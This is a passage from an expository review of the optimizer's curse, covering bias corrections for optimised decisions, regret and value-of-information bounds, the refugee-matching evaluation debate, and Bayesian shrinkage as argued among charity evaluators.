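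The proofs assume that the estimates are unbiased and have normal errors with known variances, that the objective is linear in the uncertain quantities, and that the chooser knows the feasible set. The set can have gaps, so the proofs also cover problems restricted to whole numbers. The errors can be correlated if the chooser knows the correlations. Errors that are not quite normal, or assumed variances that are slightly wrong, add a bias that grows with the discrepancy.

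The correction is reliable when the decision is stable, meaning that new data about one cost would change few of the decision's other components. Gupta and colleagues prove strong guarantees for problems that almost separate into small, independent ones, such as a company offering coupons to many types of customer from a single budget. Without the budget, the company could decide about each type separately. When only a few such constraints link the small problems, the relative error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse fourth root of the number of unknowns, apart from logarithmic factors, so sixteen times as many unknowns would roughly halve it.

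These guarantees also hold for someone who uses the corrected values to choose a decision rule. Choosing this way could bring back the optimizer's curse, but Gupta and colleagues bound the largest error over the whole class of rules, so the bound also applies to the chosen rule.

The Variance Gradient Correction was tested on a plan to send defibrillators by drone to people in cardiac arrest in Ontario. The planner chooses depots from 31 police, fire and paramedic stations and decides which locations each depot serves. With two samples of data and up to 3,200 simulated emergencies, the correction's bias shrank as the problem grew, but the bias of cross-validation did not. The plan selected with the correction saved 1.43% more time than the one selected with cross-validation. For patients more than 600 seconds from a depot, it saved 13.8% more.

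Gupta and colleagues took the locations and ambulance times from real records but simulated the estimation errors, drawing them from normal distributions with known variances. The test therefore shows how the method performs when its main assumption holds.

This bias can also arise when a company wants to evaluate a choice it makes before the optimisation. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, give the example of a ride-hailing platform that considers paying drivers a bonus. The bonus changes the cost of each possible match, and the platform then looks for the cheapest way to match drivers with riders. Even if the predicted cost of every match is unbiased, the predicted cost of the cheapest matching is too low on average, so a comparison of bonus schemes can go wrong. Guo and colleagues correct for this by extending a 2018 method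 that perturbs the estimates, as the Variance Gradient Correction does.

### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

The newsvendor needs a different correction, because profit is not linear in demand. The approximate formula of Iyengar and colleagues gave a gap of 7 between expected and actual profit, but that calculation used the true distribution of demand. Their Optimizer's Information Criterion replaces the unknown quantities with estimates from the same data:

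corrected cost = average cost on the data − (1/n) × average of (slopeᵢ × influenceᵢ).

The slope is the rate at which the cost on observation i changes as the decision changes. The influence is the rate at which the decision changes as observation i gets more weight. If the chooser minimises average cost on the data without constraints, the influence is minus the slope divided by the curvature of the average cost. For a single decision, the amount added to the cost is then the average squared slope divided by the product of n and the curvature.

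The newsvendor can read the slopes from the sales records, where each slope is a gain of 7 or a loss of 3 on one more paper. The curvature is the selling price times the density of demand at the chosen order, so the newsvendor has to estimate how often demand comes close to that order. This density is the same kind of quantity as the density of near-ties among the 100 projects.

Iyengar and colleagues prove that the remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/n if the cost is smooth enough and the average cost is curved near the chosen decision. Their result covers constrained problems and decisions based on a wrong model of the data. The criterion differs from leave-one-out cross-validation by an amount that also shrinks faster than 1/n, but it requires solving the problem only once, while cross-validation requires solving it n more times. For linear programs, which have no curvature, they add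 a small smooth penalty on concentrated decisions, apply the formula and then remove the penalty.

The criterion generalises one that Akaike published in 1974 for comparing statistical models. If the cost is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data, and the model is correct, the average squared slope equals the curvature. Each parameter then adds 1/n, which gives Akaike's penalty on the number of parameters. But a model that fits demand well may not lead to the best order. In newsvendor tests with exponential and normal models of demand, Iyengar and colleagues found that their criterion selected better decisions than Akaike's.

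They also tested the criterion on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The investor protected against errors in the data by planning for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. On a scale where zero means trusting the data completely, the best setting was 1. Zero looked best by the uncorrected in-sample values, but the criterion gave the correct setting. Five-fold cross-validation overestimated the cost.

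The estimate is still imprecise after the bias is removed. Over 30 days, the newsvendor's average profit has a standard error of about 43, six times the bias of 7, so Iyengar and colleagues do not claim that the correction reduces the mean squared error. The correction matters more when comparing decisions on the same data. A run of busy days raises the apparent profit of every order quantity, so a comparison cancels much of the random error. The bias does not fully cancel, because it is larger for decisions that follow the data more closely.

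### Why regret is harder to estimate

These corrections estimate the true value of the chosen decision. Regret also depends on v(c), the lowest cost achievable if the true costs c were known. When the errors are normal, no estimator of v(c) is unbiased for every possible c. The average of any estimator changes smoothly with the true cost, so it cannot equal v(c) everywhere if v(c) has a kink, as it does at the break-even point of a yes-or-no project.

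Someone choosing among the 100 projects can therefore estimate that the selection is worth about 3, but has no equally reliable way to learn that a perfect selection would be worth 14. The estimated disappointment still gives an upper limit on regret, since expected regret never exceeds expected disappointment when estimates are unbiased. Here the limit is 15.39 and the regret is 11.03. If the decision rule is affine, regret is exactly half the expected disappointment, and Stein's identity gives both. Halving the disappointment for the 100 projects would put the regret at 7.7, which is far too low.

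### Computing the value of perfect information

The value of perfect information is easier to estimate, because the chooser starts from a probability distribution for the costs, or a sample of scenarios drawn from it. In the usual method, sample average approximation, the chooser solves the problem once for the mean cost and once for each of n scenarios, then subtracts the average lowest cost across the scenarios from the lowest cost at the mean.

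The covariance formulas seldom reduce the computation needed. Aldridge compares the methods by how many times each solves the optimisation problem, and writes K for the number of noise levels used to approximate the integral.

| Method | Problems to solve | With n = 1,000 and K = 50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average approximation | n + 1 | 1,001 | Regret |
| Covariance term | n | 1,000 | Upper bound |
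| Integrated covariance | nK + n + 1 | 51,001 | Regret, upper bound and covariance profile |
| Closed form for affine rules | 0 | 0 | Regret |
| Radius bound | 0 | 0 | Upper bound |

A chooser who only wants the regret should therefore use sample average approximation, unless the rule is affine. The integrated covariance takes about 50 times as much work in this example, but it also gives the profile, which shows how much uncertainty it takes to change the decision. In the September 2026 version of her earlier paper, Aldridge stated that the covariance approach needs only one solve, however many scenarios there are. That count omits the solves that find each scenario's optimal decision, and computing the covariance requires those decisions.

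Sample average approximation also has an optimizer's curse. If the chooser estimates the mean cost from the same scenarios, the lowest cost at the estimated mean is too low on average, because v is concave, and this makes the estimated value of information too low as well. For a yes-or-no project whose cost is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the true value is 0.399σ, but an estimate from 100 scenarios averages 0.359σ, which is 10% less. This case is extreme because the project exactly breaks even at the mean. Aldridge proves that the bias is never more than 1/√n times the radius bound described below.

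When a single decision is best at the mean cost, the chooser can also compute an ordinary confidence interval for the loss. The estimate is the average loss across scenarios from acting on the mean cost. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those losses divided by √n.

### A bound without solving anything

The radius bound needs only the size of the feasible set and the variances of the costs. Let D be the radius of the set, meaning the greatest length √(z₁² + z₂² + …) of any feasible decision. The slope of the value function is always a feasible decision, so moving the costs by some distance changes v by at most D times that distance. The average distance between the costs and their mean is at most the square root of their total variance. Therefore

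expected regret ≤ D × √(sum of the cost variances).

The radius D is often easy to find. A portfolio without short sales has D = 1. A route is a vector of ones and zeros, so its Euclidean norm is the square root of the number of segments it uses. The shortest routes across a grid with k points on each side use 2(k − 1) segments, which gives D = √8 for the 5×5 grid. In one example for that grid, the September paper uses 8 instead of √8 and gets a bound of 66 minutes. The correct bound is about 23 minutes.

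Aldridge compared the bound with the actual regret on grids of increasing size. In her table, the row labelled "regret" lists the radius, and the unlabelled row beneath it lists the regret. The figures below correct this labelling.

| Grid | Radius D | Regret | Radius bound | Bound divided by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 10.81 | 4.05 |
| 20×20 | 6.16 | 15.40 | 102.65 | 6.67 |
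| 30×30 | 7.62 | 24.10 | 191.84 | 7.96 |

The bound is four times the regret on the smallest grid and eight times on the largest. In another of her examples, choosing which of 20 items to load into a limited space, the bound is 44.35 and the regret 9.58. A chooser can use such a bound to rule out a study priced above it, but not to show that a study is worth buying.

The bound gets looser on larger grids because it counts the uncertainty of every segment. A route uses 8 of the 40 segments in the 5×5 grid, but only 58 of the 1,740 in the 30×30 grid. Most of the variance in the larger grid is on segments that the traveller will never take, and much of it could not change the choice of route.

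## Do accurate models and held-out data remove the bias?

The corrections described so far assume that the estimates are unbiased, or nearly so. This assumption is reasonable when every option has its own measurements, but it is harder to justify when the chooser picks a separate option for each person, because each person has received only one. A resettlement agency that sent a refugee to Denver knows whether she found work there, but not whether she would have found work in Atlanta. So the agency trains a model on past refugees, predicts each new refugee's chance of a job in each city, and picks the assignment with the highest predicted total. It then usually uses the same model to estimate how much this assignment would raise employment.

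Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined how common this practice is by searching ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model, optimise a decision with it and report the gain. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and the researchers read the 111 papers that remained. Of these, 55 fitted the description, and all but two valued their decisions with a predictive model. Thirty-five of those 53 papers used the same model that had selected the decisions, and the other 18 re-estimated a model of the same kind. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

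The survey covers one journal and only papers whose abstracts report a gain. It doesn't show how much any of the 53 papers overstated its results.

### Four reasons to trust the model

Many of the papers gave no reason for trusting the model's valuation. Bastani and colleagues sort the reasons they did find, and others that seem plausible, into four:

- The model predicts well on new data, changes little when retrained on a different sample, and is calibrated.
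- The historical data come from random assignment, so the people who received one option resemble those who received another.
- The model family is flexible enough to contain the true relationship.
- One part of the data trains the model that selects the decisions, and a separate part trains the model that values them.

The papers most often considered accuracy (25 papers), followed by stability (19) and calibration (seven). Four papers trained a separate valuation model on held-out data. None had data from a randomised trial.

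Together these reasons seem to make a good case. Random assignment and a flexible model should make the predictions unbiased, and splitting the data should make the errors in the valuation independent of the decisions. The disappointment formula shows where the case can fail. Write ĉ₁ for the estimates that select the decision and ĉ₂ for the estimates that value it. If the two are independent and ĉ₂ has bias b, then

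expected disappointment = −b·E[π(ĉ₁)].

Splitting the data removes the covariance due to noise but leaves the bias term. Two models of the same kind, trained on the same kind of data, tend to share their biases. The optimiser then favours options whose costs ĉ₁ underestimates, and ĉ₂ underestimates the costs of the same options.

Suppose three bridge designs would each cost 100 million dollars, but the engineers' handbook leaves out 50 million of foundation work for one of them. The town asks a second team, using the same handbook, to check the first team's figures. The two teams make independent random errors, but both estimate that the design with the omission will cost about 50 million, so the town builds it and pays 100 million.

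### A model of the wrong shape

Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which this happens even though the usual checks look good. In one, the model has the wrong shape. For example, a drug's benefit might rise steadily with the dose, from 0 at no dose to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drop to 0 at the maximum. The historical doses are random and spread evenly over the whole range, and the data are unlimited and noiseless. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin.

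Their formula gives the line a slope of 99.5. The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit, and its error is less than 1.5 for 99% of doses. But it predicts the greatest benefit, 99.5, at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data does not correct this error, because each half gives the same line.

The disappointment here is 99.5, all of it bias, and the real loss is about as large. The best dose would have given a benefit of 100, so the regret is 100. With unbiased estimates, regret could not exceed disappointment on average.

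Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a benefit that collapses over the last 1% of the range is unrealistic. They needed it because their example has only one dimension. A model with many personal characteristics and many options has far more places where a large error can occur with little effect on average accuracy.

### A model of the right shape with too little data

The other example meets all four conditions. Refugees go to town A or town B, and each refugee has a single characteristic x, with a standard normal distribution. In either town, the outcome is bx plus noise, where b is positive, so it makes no difference who goes where. In the past, almost everyone went to B.

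The model has a coefficient for x and another for x in town B only. For someone in B, the prediction depends only on the sum of the two coefficients, so the historical data do little to determine how b is divided between them. The analyst uses ridge regression, which keeps estimates stable by penalising the sum of the squared coefficients. Putting all of b on one coefficient gives a penalty of b², while an equal split gives b²/2, so the model splits b equally. It then correctly predicts bx in town B but wrongly predicts bx/2 in town A.

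For a refugee with a negative x, town A now looks better. The optimiser sends everyone with a negative x to A and everyone else to B, and the predicted average gain is

b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b.

The true gain is zero. The model's errors for town A average zero over all refugees, because it is too optimistic about those with a negative x and too pessimistic about the rest. But the optimiser sends only those with a negative x there. A model trained on a fresh sample splits b in the same way, so it appears to confirm the predicted gain. There is no regret in this example because every assignment is equally good.

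In the proof, the share of refugees sent to town A shrinks as the data grow. If that share stayed fixed, the model would eventually predict, correctly, that the town makes no difference. The direction of the bias also depends on which coefficients are penalised. If the penalty applied only to the coefficient specific to town B, the model would assign all of b to the other coefficient and predict no gain.

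### What a calibration check misses

A model that passes the usual calibration check can still fail like this, because the check is weaker than the strict calibration that removes disappointment. Strict calibration concerns the estimates for every option, including those a person did not receive. The usual check groups past cases by the prediction for the option each person did receive, and compares the average prediction in each group with the average outcome.

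In the dose example, when the predictions are checked in ten equal groups, the top group has an average prediction of 94.5 and an average benefit of 90.9. This gap looks tolerable, even though the prediction for the chosen dose is wrong by 99.5. In the two-town example, nearly all past cases come from town B, where the predictions are right.

### Refugees whom no assignment could help

Bastani and colleagues simulated a real application, the assignment of refugees to locations, to see how large the bias could be in practice. In 2018 Bansak and others proposed in *Science* that agencies use a predictive model to make these assignments, and in 2021 Ahani and others developed a similar tool. Both groups estimated the value of their assignments with the same model that had chosen them. Published gains in employment range from 22% to 75%.

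The simulation imitates the American data from the 2018 study. It has 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees to train the model and 1,000 new ones to assign. The simulated refugees match the published distributions of age, education, country of origin and other characteristics. The simulation places past refugees at random, in the proportions observed for each location. Each refugee's chance of finding work is the average of two numbers, one that depends only on the refugee and one that depends only on the location.

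This means no assignment can beat random placement once every location is full. Suppose one refugee contributes 30 percentage points to the chance of a job and another 10, while one town contributes 20 and another 5. The two refugees' chances add up to 65 points under either assignment.

The boosted-tree method of the 2018 study nevertheless predicted a gain of around 60% over repeated simulations, which would raise an employment rate of 34% to about 54%. A penalised logistic regression and a set of random forests gave smaller but still spurious gains. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the three methods, because their order changed under other settings.

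Ahani and others used another check, which draws new training sets by resampling the original one, retrains the model on each, and values the same assignment with every retrained model. They found consistently positive gains and took them as a sign of robustness. In the simulation, this check left the logistic regression with at least as much bias as before. The bias of the boosted trees shrank but was still large. The random forests lost most of their bias, but in other versions of the simulation they had sizeable errors in both directions.

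A resampled training set contains about 63% of the original records, so its errors resemble those of the original. The simulation did not include a valuation model trained on an entirely separate sample. The case against full sample splitting therefore rests on the two constructed examples, and some of the 60% is probably ordinary noise that a separate sample would remove.

The simulation shows that this valuation method can report a large gain when there is none. It does not show that the real assignments failed, because in reality some refugees may well do better in some places than in others.

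### Counting only the cases that match

Inverse propensity weighting estimates the value of a decision rule without predicting what would have happened. It uses only the past refugees who went where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights each by one divided by the probability of that placement. Suppose the algorithm recommends Denver for a refugee who had a 5% chance of going there. If she went there, she counts as 20 people, and otherwise she counts as zero. She counts as one person on average, so the weighted total is right on average.

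For this valuation to work, the analyst must know the historical placement probabilities or be able to estimate them from recorded characteristics. Every recommended placement must have had some chance of happening, and one refugee's placement must not affect another's prospects. The analyst must also value the rule on outcomes that were not used to choose it.

However, the estimate has a high variance. With 1,000 refugees and 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 refugees would match. If about a third of them find work, the estimated employment rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Unequal location sizes add to the problem, because a refugee who matches at a location with a probability of 1% counts as 100 people.

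A variant called augmented weighting starts from the model's predictions for everyone and uses the matching cases to correct them. If the probabilities are right, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, and a good model makes it more precise.

Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. With very little data, the model is visibly unstable and nobody trusts it. With a great deal, weighting gives a precise estimate. With a medium amount, such as data on some 30,000 refugees, the model passes the usual checks, but weighting is too noisy to show whether the model is wrong.

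### The response from the refugee-matching researchers

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the refugee studies. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used weighting to re-estimate the value of the original 2018 assignments, with the same data and models. The agency's placement of refugees without family ties had been close to random, and 33.7% of those in the test data had found work.

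| Method | Estimated employment rate | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | 46.9% | 13.2 | none given |
| Weighting | 47.9% | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented weighting | 43.2% | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented weighting with observed match rates | 44.5% | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The last row replaces each location's historical probability with the share of recommended refugees who actually went there.

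Bansak and colleagues repeated the exercise in ten versions. Some used a newer model and all the agency's free placements in 2016, some estimated the historical probabilities, and some merged the smallest locations to reduce the variance. All 30 estimates based on weighting were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, though six of their intervals included zero. The estimates reuse the same refugees, so they are not independent.

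They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 result. The estimates favour a real gain and show no sign that the model was too optimistic overall, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. On the original data, simple weighting gives a gain one point above the model's figure, with a standard error of about seven points, so this comparison could not reliably detect a 10-point overstatement by the model.

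Bansak and colleagues also suggest why their models may have avoided the bias. Boosted trees pull predictions towards the average, so they may understate how much the best location differs from the others. A model that does this can find a good assignment and still underestimate its benefit. The opposite happened in the example with two towns, where the penalty created a difference that did not exist. The newer model is Bayesian, so its predictions are calibrated in the strict sense if its prior assumptions are right.

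A randomised trial of the assignments would avoid most of these difficulties. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI), Switzerland has been running one since 2020 with GeoMatch, a tool from the same research group. An undated account, the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, describes a pilot with more than 1,000 families. The pilot measures employment after three years, and its results were not yet ready to analyse when the account was written.

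### Choosing decisions whose gain is easier to verify

If weighting is too noisy to verify the gain from an optimised rule, the chooser can look for a rule whose gain is easier to verify. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes balancing a rule's expected gain with the expected z-score of the weighted estimate (the estimated gain divided by its standard error). A higher z-score makes a test on new data more likely to find a statistically significant gain.

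Their method gives each person a probability of receiving each option. With one treatment and a control group, it starts from the historical probabilities and moves each person towards the option with the better prediction. It moves people fastest when their predicted benefit is large and the estimate of it has little noise. At first the expected gain and its standard error grow in proportion, so the z-score stays the same. Once someone's probability reaches 0 or 1, moving the others further raises the expected gain but lowers the z-score. If this continues until every probability is 0 or 1, the result is the usual rule, which gives everyone the option with the highest prediction.

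Staying close to the historical probabilities reduces the noise in a gain estimated by weighting. The estimate multiplies each person's outcome by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the option they received, minus 1. If a person's probabilities have not changed, this multiplier is zero and their outcome adds no noise. In one of their examples, two people benefit equally from a treatment that each historically had an even chance of receiving. If one person's outcome is ten times as noisy as the other's, treating both can give an expected z-score of 2, while the best mixture of probabilities gives 10.

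Bastani and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which 680,000 US pharmacy patients received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They trained random forests on about 475,000 patients and kept about 203,000 for testing. The forests predicted that choosing the best message for each patient would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. A weighted estimate from the test data was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The messages were assigned at random and the test patients were not used in training, so this is evidence from real data that a model can overestimate the benefit of the choices it recommends even when the data are good.

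The new method found a rule with a similar gain of 3.5% that was significant at the 95% level. The rule assigned a single message to about half the patients and chose at random among several for the rest. Bastani and colleagues identify this rule by its test result, which suggests they picked it after testing the whole range of rules. If so, the 95% is somewhat optimistic. They themselves advise choosing one rule before the test.

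They also simulated refugee placement with three levels of difference in how well locations suit particular refugees. The predictive model estimated large gains in all three cases. When there was no difference, no rule from the new method showed a significant gain. When the differences were small, the usual rule's gain was not significant at the 95% level, while the new method found rules with similar gains that were significant at levels up to 99%.

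The method does not correct the model's predictions, which were also far too high for the vaccination rules the method selected. Requiring more certainty can also reduce the gain. In the vaccination data, a rule that passed at the 99% level achieved half the improvement of the one that passed at 95%.

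## Can the loss be avoided?

A correction that leaves the decision unchanged can reduce disappointment but not regret. To reduce regret, the chooser has to pick a different option, using either new information or a better interpretation of existing information. Smith and Winkler, who named the curse, proposed Bayesian shrinkage as a remedy. It always changes the forecast and sometimes changes the choice. They worked with values rather than costs, so the best option in their analysis is the one with the highest value.

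### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

People who evaluate an option usually know something about options of that kind before they look at the evidence. A prior is a probability distribution that describes this knowledge. Suppose the prior for the true value μ is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the evaluation gives an estimate V with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ. Set

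w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

and write the true value as μ = m + w(V − m) + r, where r is whatever is left over. The covariance between r and V is τ² − w(τ² + σ²), which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so r averages zero whatever V turns out to be. Therefore

E[μ | V] = m + w(V − m).

This is the posterior mean, the average true value of options estimated at V. It lies between the prior mean and the estimate, and is closer to the prior mean when the estimate is noisier.

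If the prior is right, posterior means are calibrated, so choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives zero expected disappointment, as it would with any calibrated estimates. This choice also does at least as well on average as any other based on the same evidence.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for companies that, like their employer, Meta, launch only the product changes whose test results pass a threshold. Dropping the changes that fail multiplies the joint probability of each surviving effect and its estimate by a constant, and multiplies the probability of the estimate alone by the same constant. The posterior is the first probability divided by the second, so the constant cancels and the posterior mean needs no further correction.

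The proof averages over true values as well as errors, so it covers a company that tests many different changes, but not one that tests a single change many times and keeps only the successes. Suppose the change has no effect, the prior has mean zero, the prior and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the company keeps results above 1.645. The estimates it keeps average 2.06. Shrinkage halves that to 1.03, which is still too high because the true effect is zero.

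### When the choice changes

If the options share a prior and their estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage moves every estimate towards the same mean by the same proportion, so the ranking and the regret don't change.

When some estimates are more reliable than others, ranking options by posterior mean can reverse their order. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Option A has an estimate of 10 and an error with standard deviation 1, so w is 0.9 and the posterior mean is 9.5. Option B has an estimate of 14 and an error with standard deviation 10, so w is only 9/109 and the posterior mean is 5.7. Someone who chooses by the raw estimates picks B, expecting 14 but getting 5.7 on average. Choosing A instead would gain 3.8 on average. B would need an estimate of 59.5 to match A's posterior mean.

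The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated the optimizer's curse for an imaginary charity evaluator choosing among 30 charities. The charities' true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities, called "grounded", and 200 for the other half, called "speculative". Over 10,000 runs, a speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time. Choosing between the top grounded and the top speculative charity by raw estimate picked the worse one about 70% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing by raw estimate.

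Shrinkage multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With these weights, the evaluator chose a grounded charity 90% of the time, chose correctly 75% of the time and saved more lives than with any other strategy. But titotal had set the spread of the true effects and so knew the right weights.

### Learning the prior from the options

A hierarchical model treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the options' estimated values. These estimates vary because the true values differ, with variance τ², and because of errors, with variance σ², so their variance is τ² + σ². Subtracting σ² from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ².

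A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Nine boxes of gold coins are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each label is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. A tenth box is accurately labelled 50. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight w is therefore 0.07, and the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. Each of the nine boxes actually held 45 coins.

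The margin was thin, though. With a weight of 0.13, the box marked 60 would have been the better choice, and nine labels give only a rough estimate of a variance.

Berman and colleagues warn of this problem in product tests with few versions. With two versions, their formula sets the learned variance to zero whenever the scores differ by less than the standard error of the difference, and the method then gives both versions the same value. This happens 68% of the time if the versions are equally good. If one version is far better than the rest, shrinkage can understate its value.

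They also ran simulations calibrated to Optimizely, a commercial testing platform where many tested changes have little or no effect. Shrinkage gave the forecasts with the lowest mean squared error. Cross-fitting, which picks a version using each half of the data and evaluates it on the other half, gave the least biased forecast for the chosen version. The uncorrected ranking had the lowest regret.

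Shrinkage with a single learned prior reduces the estimate for a real breakthrough by the same proportion as the estimate for a fluke, if their errors are equally large. The hybrid method of Mudd and colleagues instead gives each experiment its own prior variance, which is (V² + τ²)/4 when the prior mean is zero, where τ² comes from past experiments. The table shows the result when τ and σ are both 1.

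| Raw estimate | Single prior | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

The hybrid formula uses each estimate twice, first to set the prior and then as evidence, so the proof of zero disappointment does not apply to it exactly. When Mudd and colleagues simulated effects that matched the normal prior, the single prior did best. When the effects were heavy-tailed, with far more extreme values than a normal distribution has, the single prior could do worse than the raw estimates, while the hybrid did better than them throughout. In a third test, launches also depended on a second metric that the analysis left out. The hybrid then had less bias than the single prior but a larger mean squared error.

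They also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and compared each estimate with the result of the repeat. The coverage figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Mean absolute error × 1,000 | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Single prior | 1.121 | 91% |
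| Hybrid | 1.012 | 91% |

The hybrid cut the average error by 21% and the single prior cut it by 12%. The uncorrected intervals already had about the right coverage, so the benefit was in the point estimates. Mudd and colleagues give no figures for the bias, but their plots show that the single prior pulls strong results too far towards the average. The test compared only forecasts, so it does not show whether Meta would have launched better changes.

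### What if the prior is wrong?

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that zero disappointment is guaranteed only if the chooser's prior matches the distribution that the true values come from. The post adds that people's priors will generally be too wide, which leaves some of the bias in place.

We can roughly estimate the size using titotal's assumptions. Suppose all 30 charities are speculative, and the evaluator's prior has the right mean but possibly the wrong spread.

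| Assumed standard deviation of true effects | Weight | Promised lives saved | Actual lives saved | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 457 | 91 | 365 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 228 | 91 | 137 |
| 100 (correct) | 0.2 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 27 | 91 | −64 |

Even a prior twice as wide as it should be removes more than half of the disappointment. The evaluator picks the same charity in every row, so the wrong prior only makes the forecast less accurate.

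If reliability differs between options, a wrong prior can also lead to a wrong choice, but it may have to be badly wrong. In the example of options A and B, the prior had a standard deviation of 3, but option A would stay ahead at any standard deviation up to 11. With the standard deviation kept at 3, it would stay ahead at any prior mean up to 9.6. People who disagree about the prior can check in this way whether their disagreement affects the decision.

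The shape of the prior matters as well. Suppose 90% of the options are worth 0, the other 10% are worth 20, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. The true values have a mean of 2 and a variance of 36, and a normal prior with that mean and variance would shrink an estimate of 20 to 12.6. The correct posterior mean is 19.9, because an option worth 0 almost never gets an estimate that high.

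### The argument among charity evaluators

Much of the argument about priors has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work where they will do the most good. Its members compare very different causes, often on weak evidence. In 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward".

Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay on the site Coverage Critic. He thinks Bayesian adjustment may work very well for an organisation with long records of both its estimates and the measured results, but most philanthropic programmes have no such records. A "wrong-way reduction", a term he takes from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't usually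 have, in this case a well-founded prior.

In his view, people fill the gap with guesses and then treat them like measured frequencies. He tries guessing the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He also rejects giving every outcome an equal probability as a general solution, because he does not accept that ignorance is a probability distribution. He recommends distrusting models outside the range where people have tested them, favouring options that look good under several models, and funding programmes with observable results.

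A Bayesian can answer that the chooser has to rank the options somehow. Taking the raw estimates at face value amounts to assuming an infinitely wide prior, which is a worse guess than most other priors. Using several models does not avoid the curse either. The number of models under which an option looks good is also a noisy score, and the option with the highest score tends to have benefited from luck. Smith's suggestions would also help someone who picked options at random, so they do not specifically address selection.

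These are good reasons to think that an evaluator can't avoid the problem by refusing to state a prior. But they don't make a guessed prior accurate, and Smith's doubt about the precision of the result still applies.

GiveWell's approach lies between the two. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that GiveWell discounts the inputs to its calculations one by one. One study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and applies little or no discount to the effect of seasonal malaria medicine because good trials agree on it. These discounts serve the same purpose as w, but without a formal prior. GiveWell's researchers find it easier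 to judge what effect on income is plausible than what cost-effectiveness is plausible for a whole programme.

GiveWell admits that it has sometimes trusted its data too much. For example, its estimates for mosquito nets differ between countries largely because of data on insecticide resistance, which it now thinks are mostly noise. It also says it does not know whether its discounts bring the estimates closer to the truth, since it rarely observes the true values.

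Noah Haber, a critic of GiveWell, proposed simulating the range of each programme's possible cost-effectiveness and ranking programmes by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell awarded his essay one of two first prizes of $20,000 in a contest for criticism of its work, but did not adopt the ranking. It argues that it has already discounted the inputs, so a second discount would make the figures lower than it believes they should be. It plans to publish more ranges. For distributing mosquito nets in Uganda, its best guess is 18 times the benefit of giving people cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 times and a 75th percentile of 27 times.

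*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for and carries out a formal Bayesian adjustment of the final estimates. GiveWell says it would prefer this to a fixed percentile, provided it first removed its existing discounts.

titotal is not fully convinced by GiveWell's defence. If two programmes have had the same scrutiny and one is still far more uncertain, GiveWell seems to treat both estimates as equally valid. That would be no mistake if both estimates were true posterior means, because calibrated estimates are free of the curse even when some are much less certain than others. So the disagreement comes down to whether the discounts are the right size, and the data that could settle it mostly don't exist.

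As titotal notes, a formal correction would require the evaluator to know how widely the true effects and the errors are spread, what shape both distributions have, and how far later scrutiny has already lowered the leading estimates. An evaluator who ignores errors that several programmes share will correct too much.

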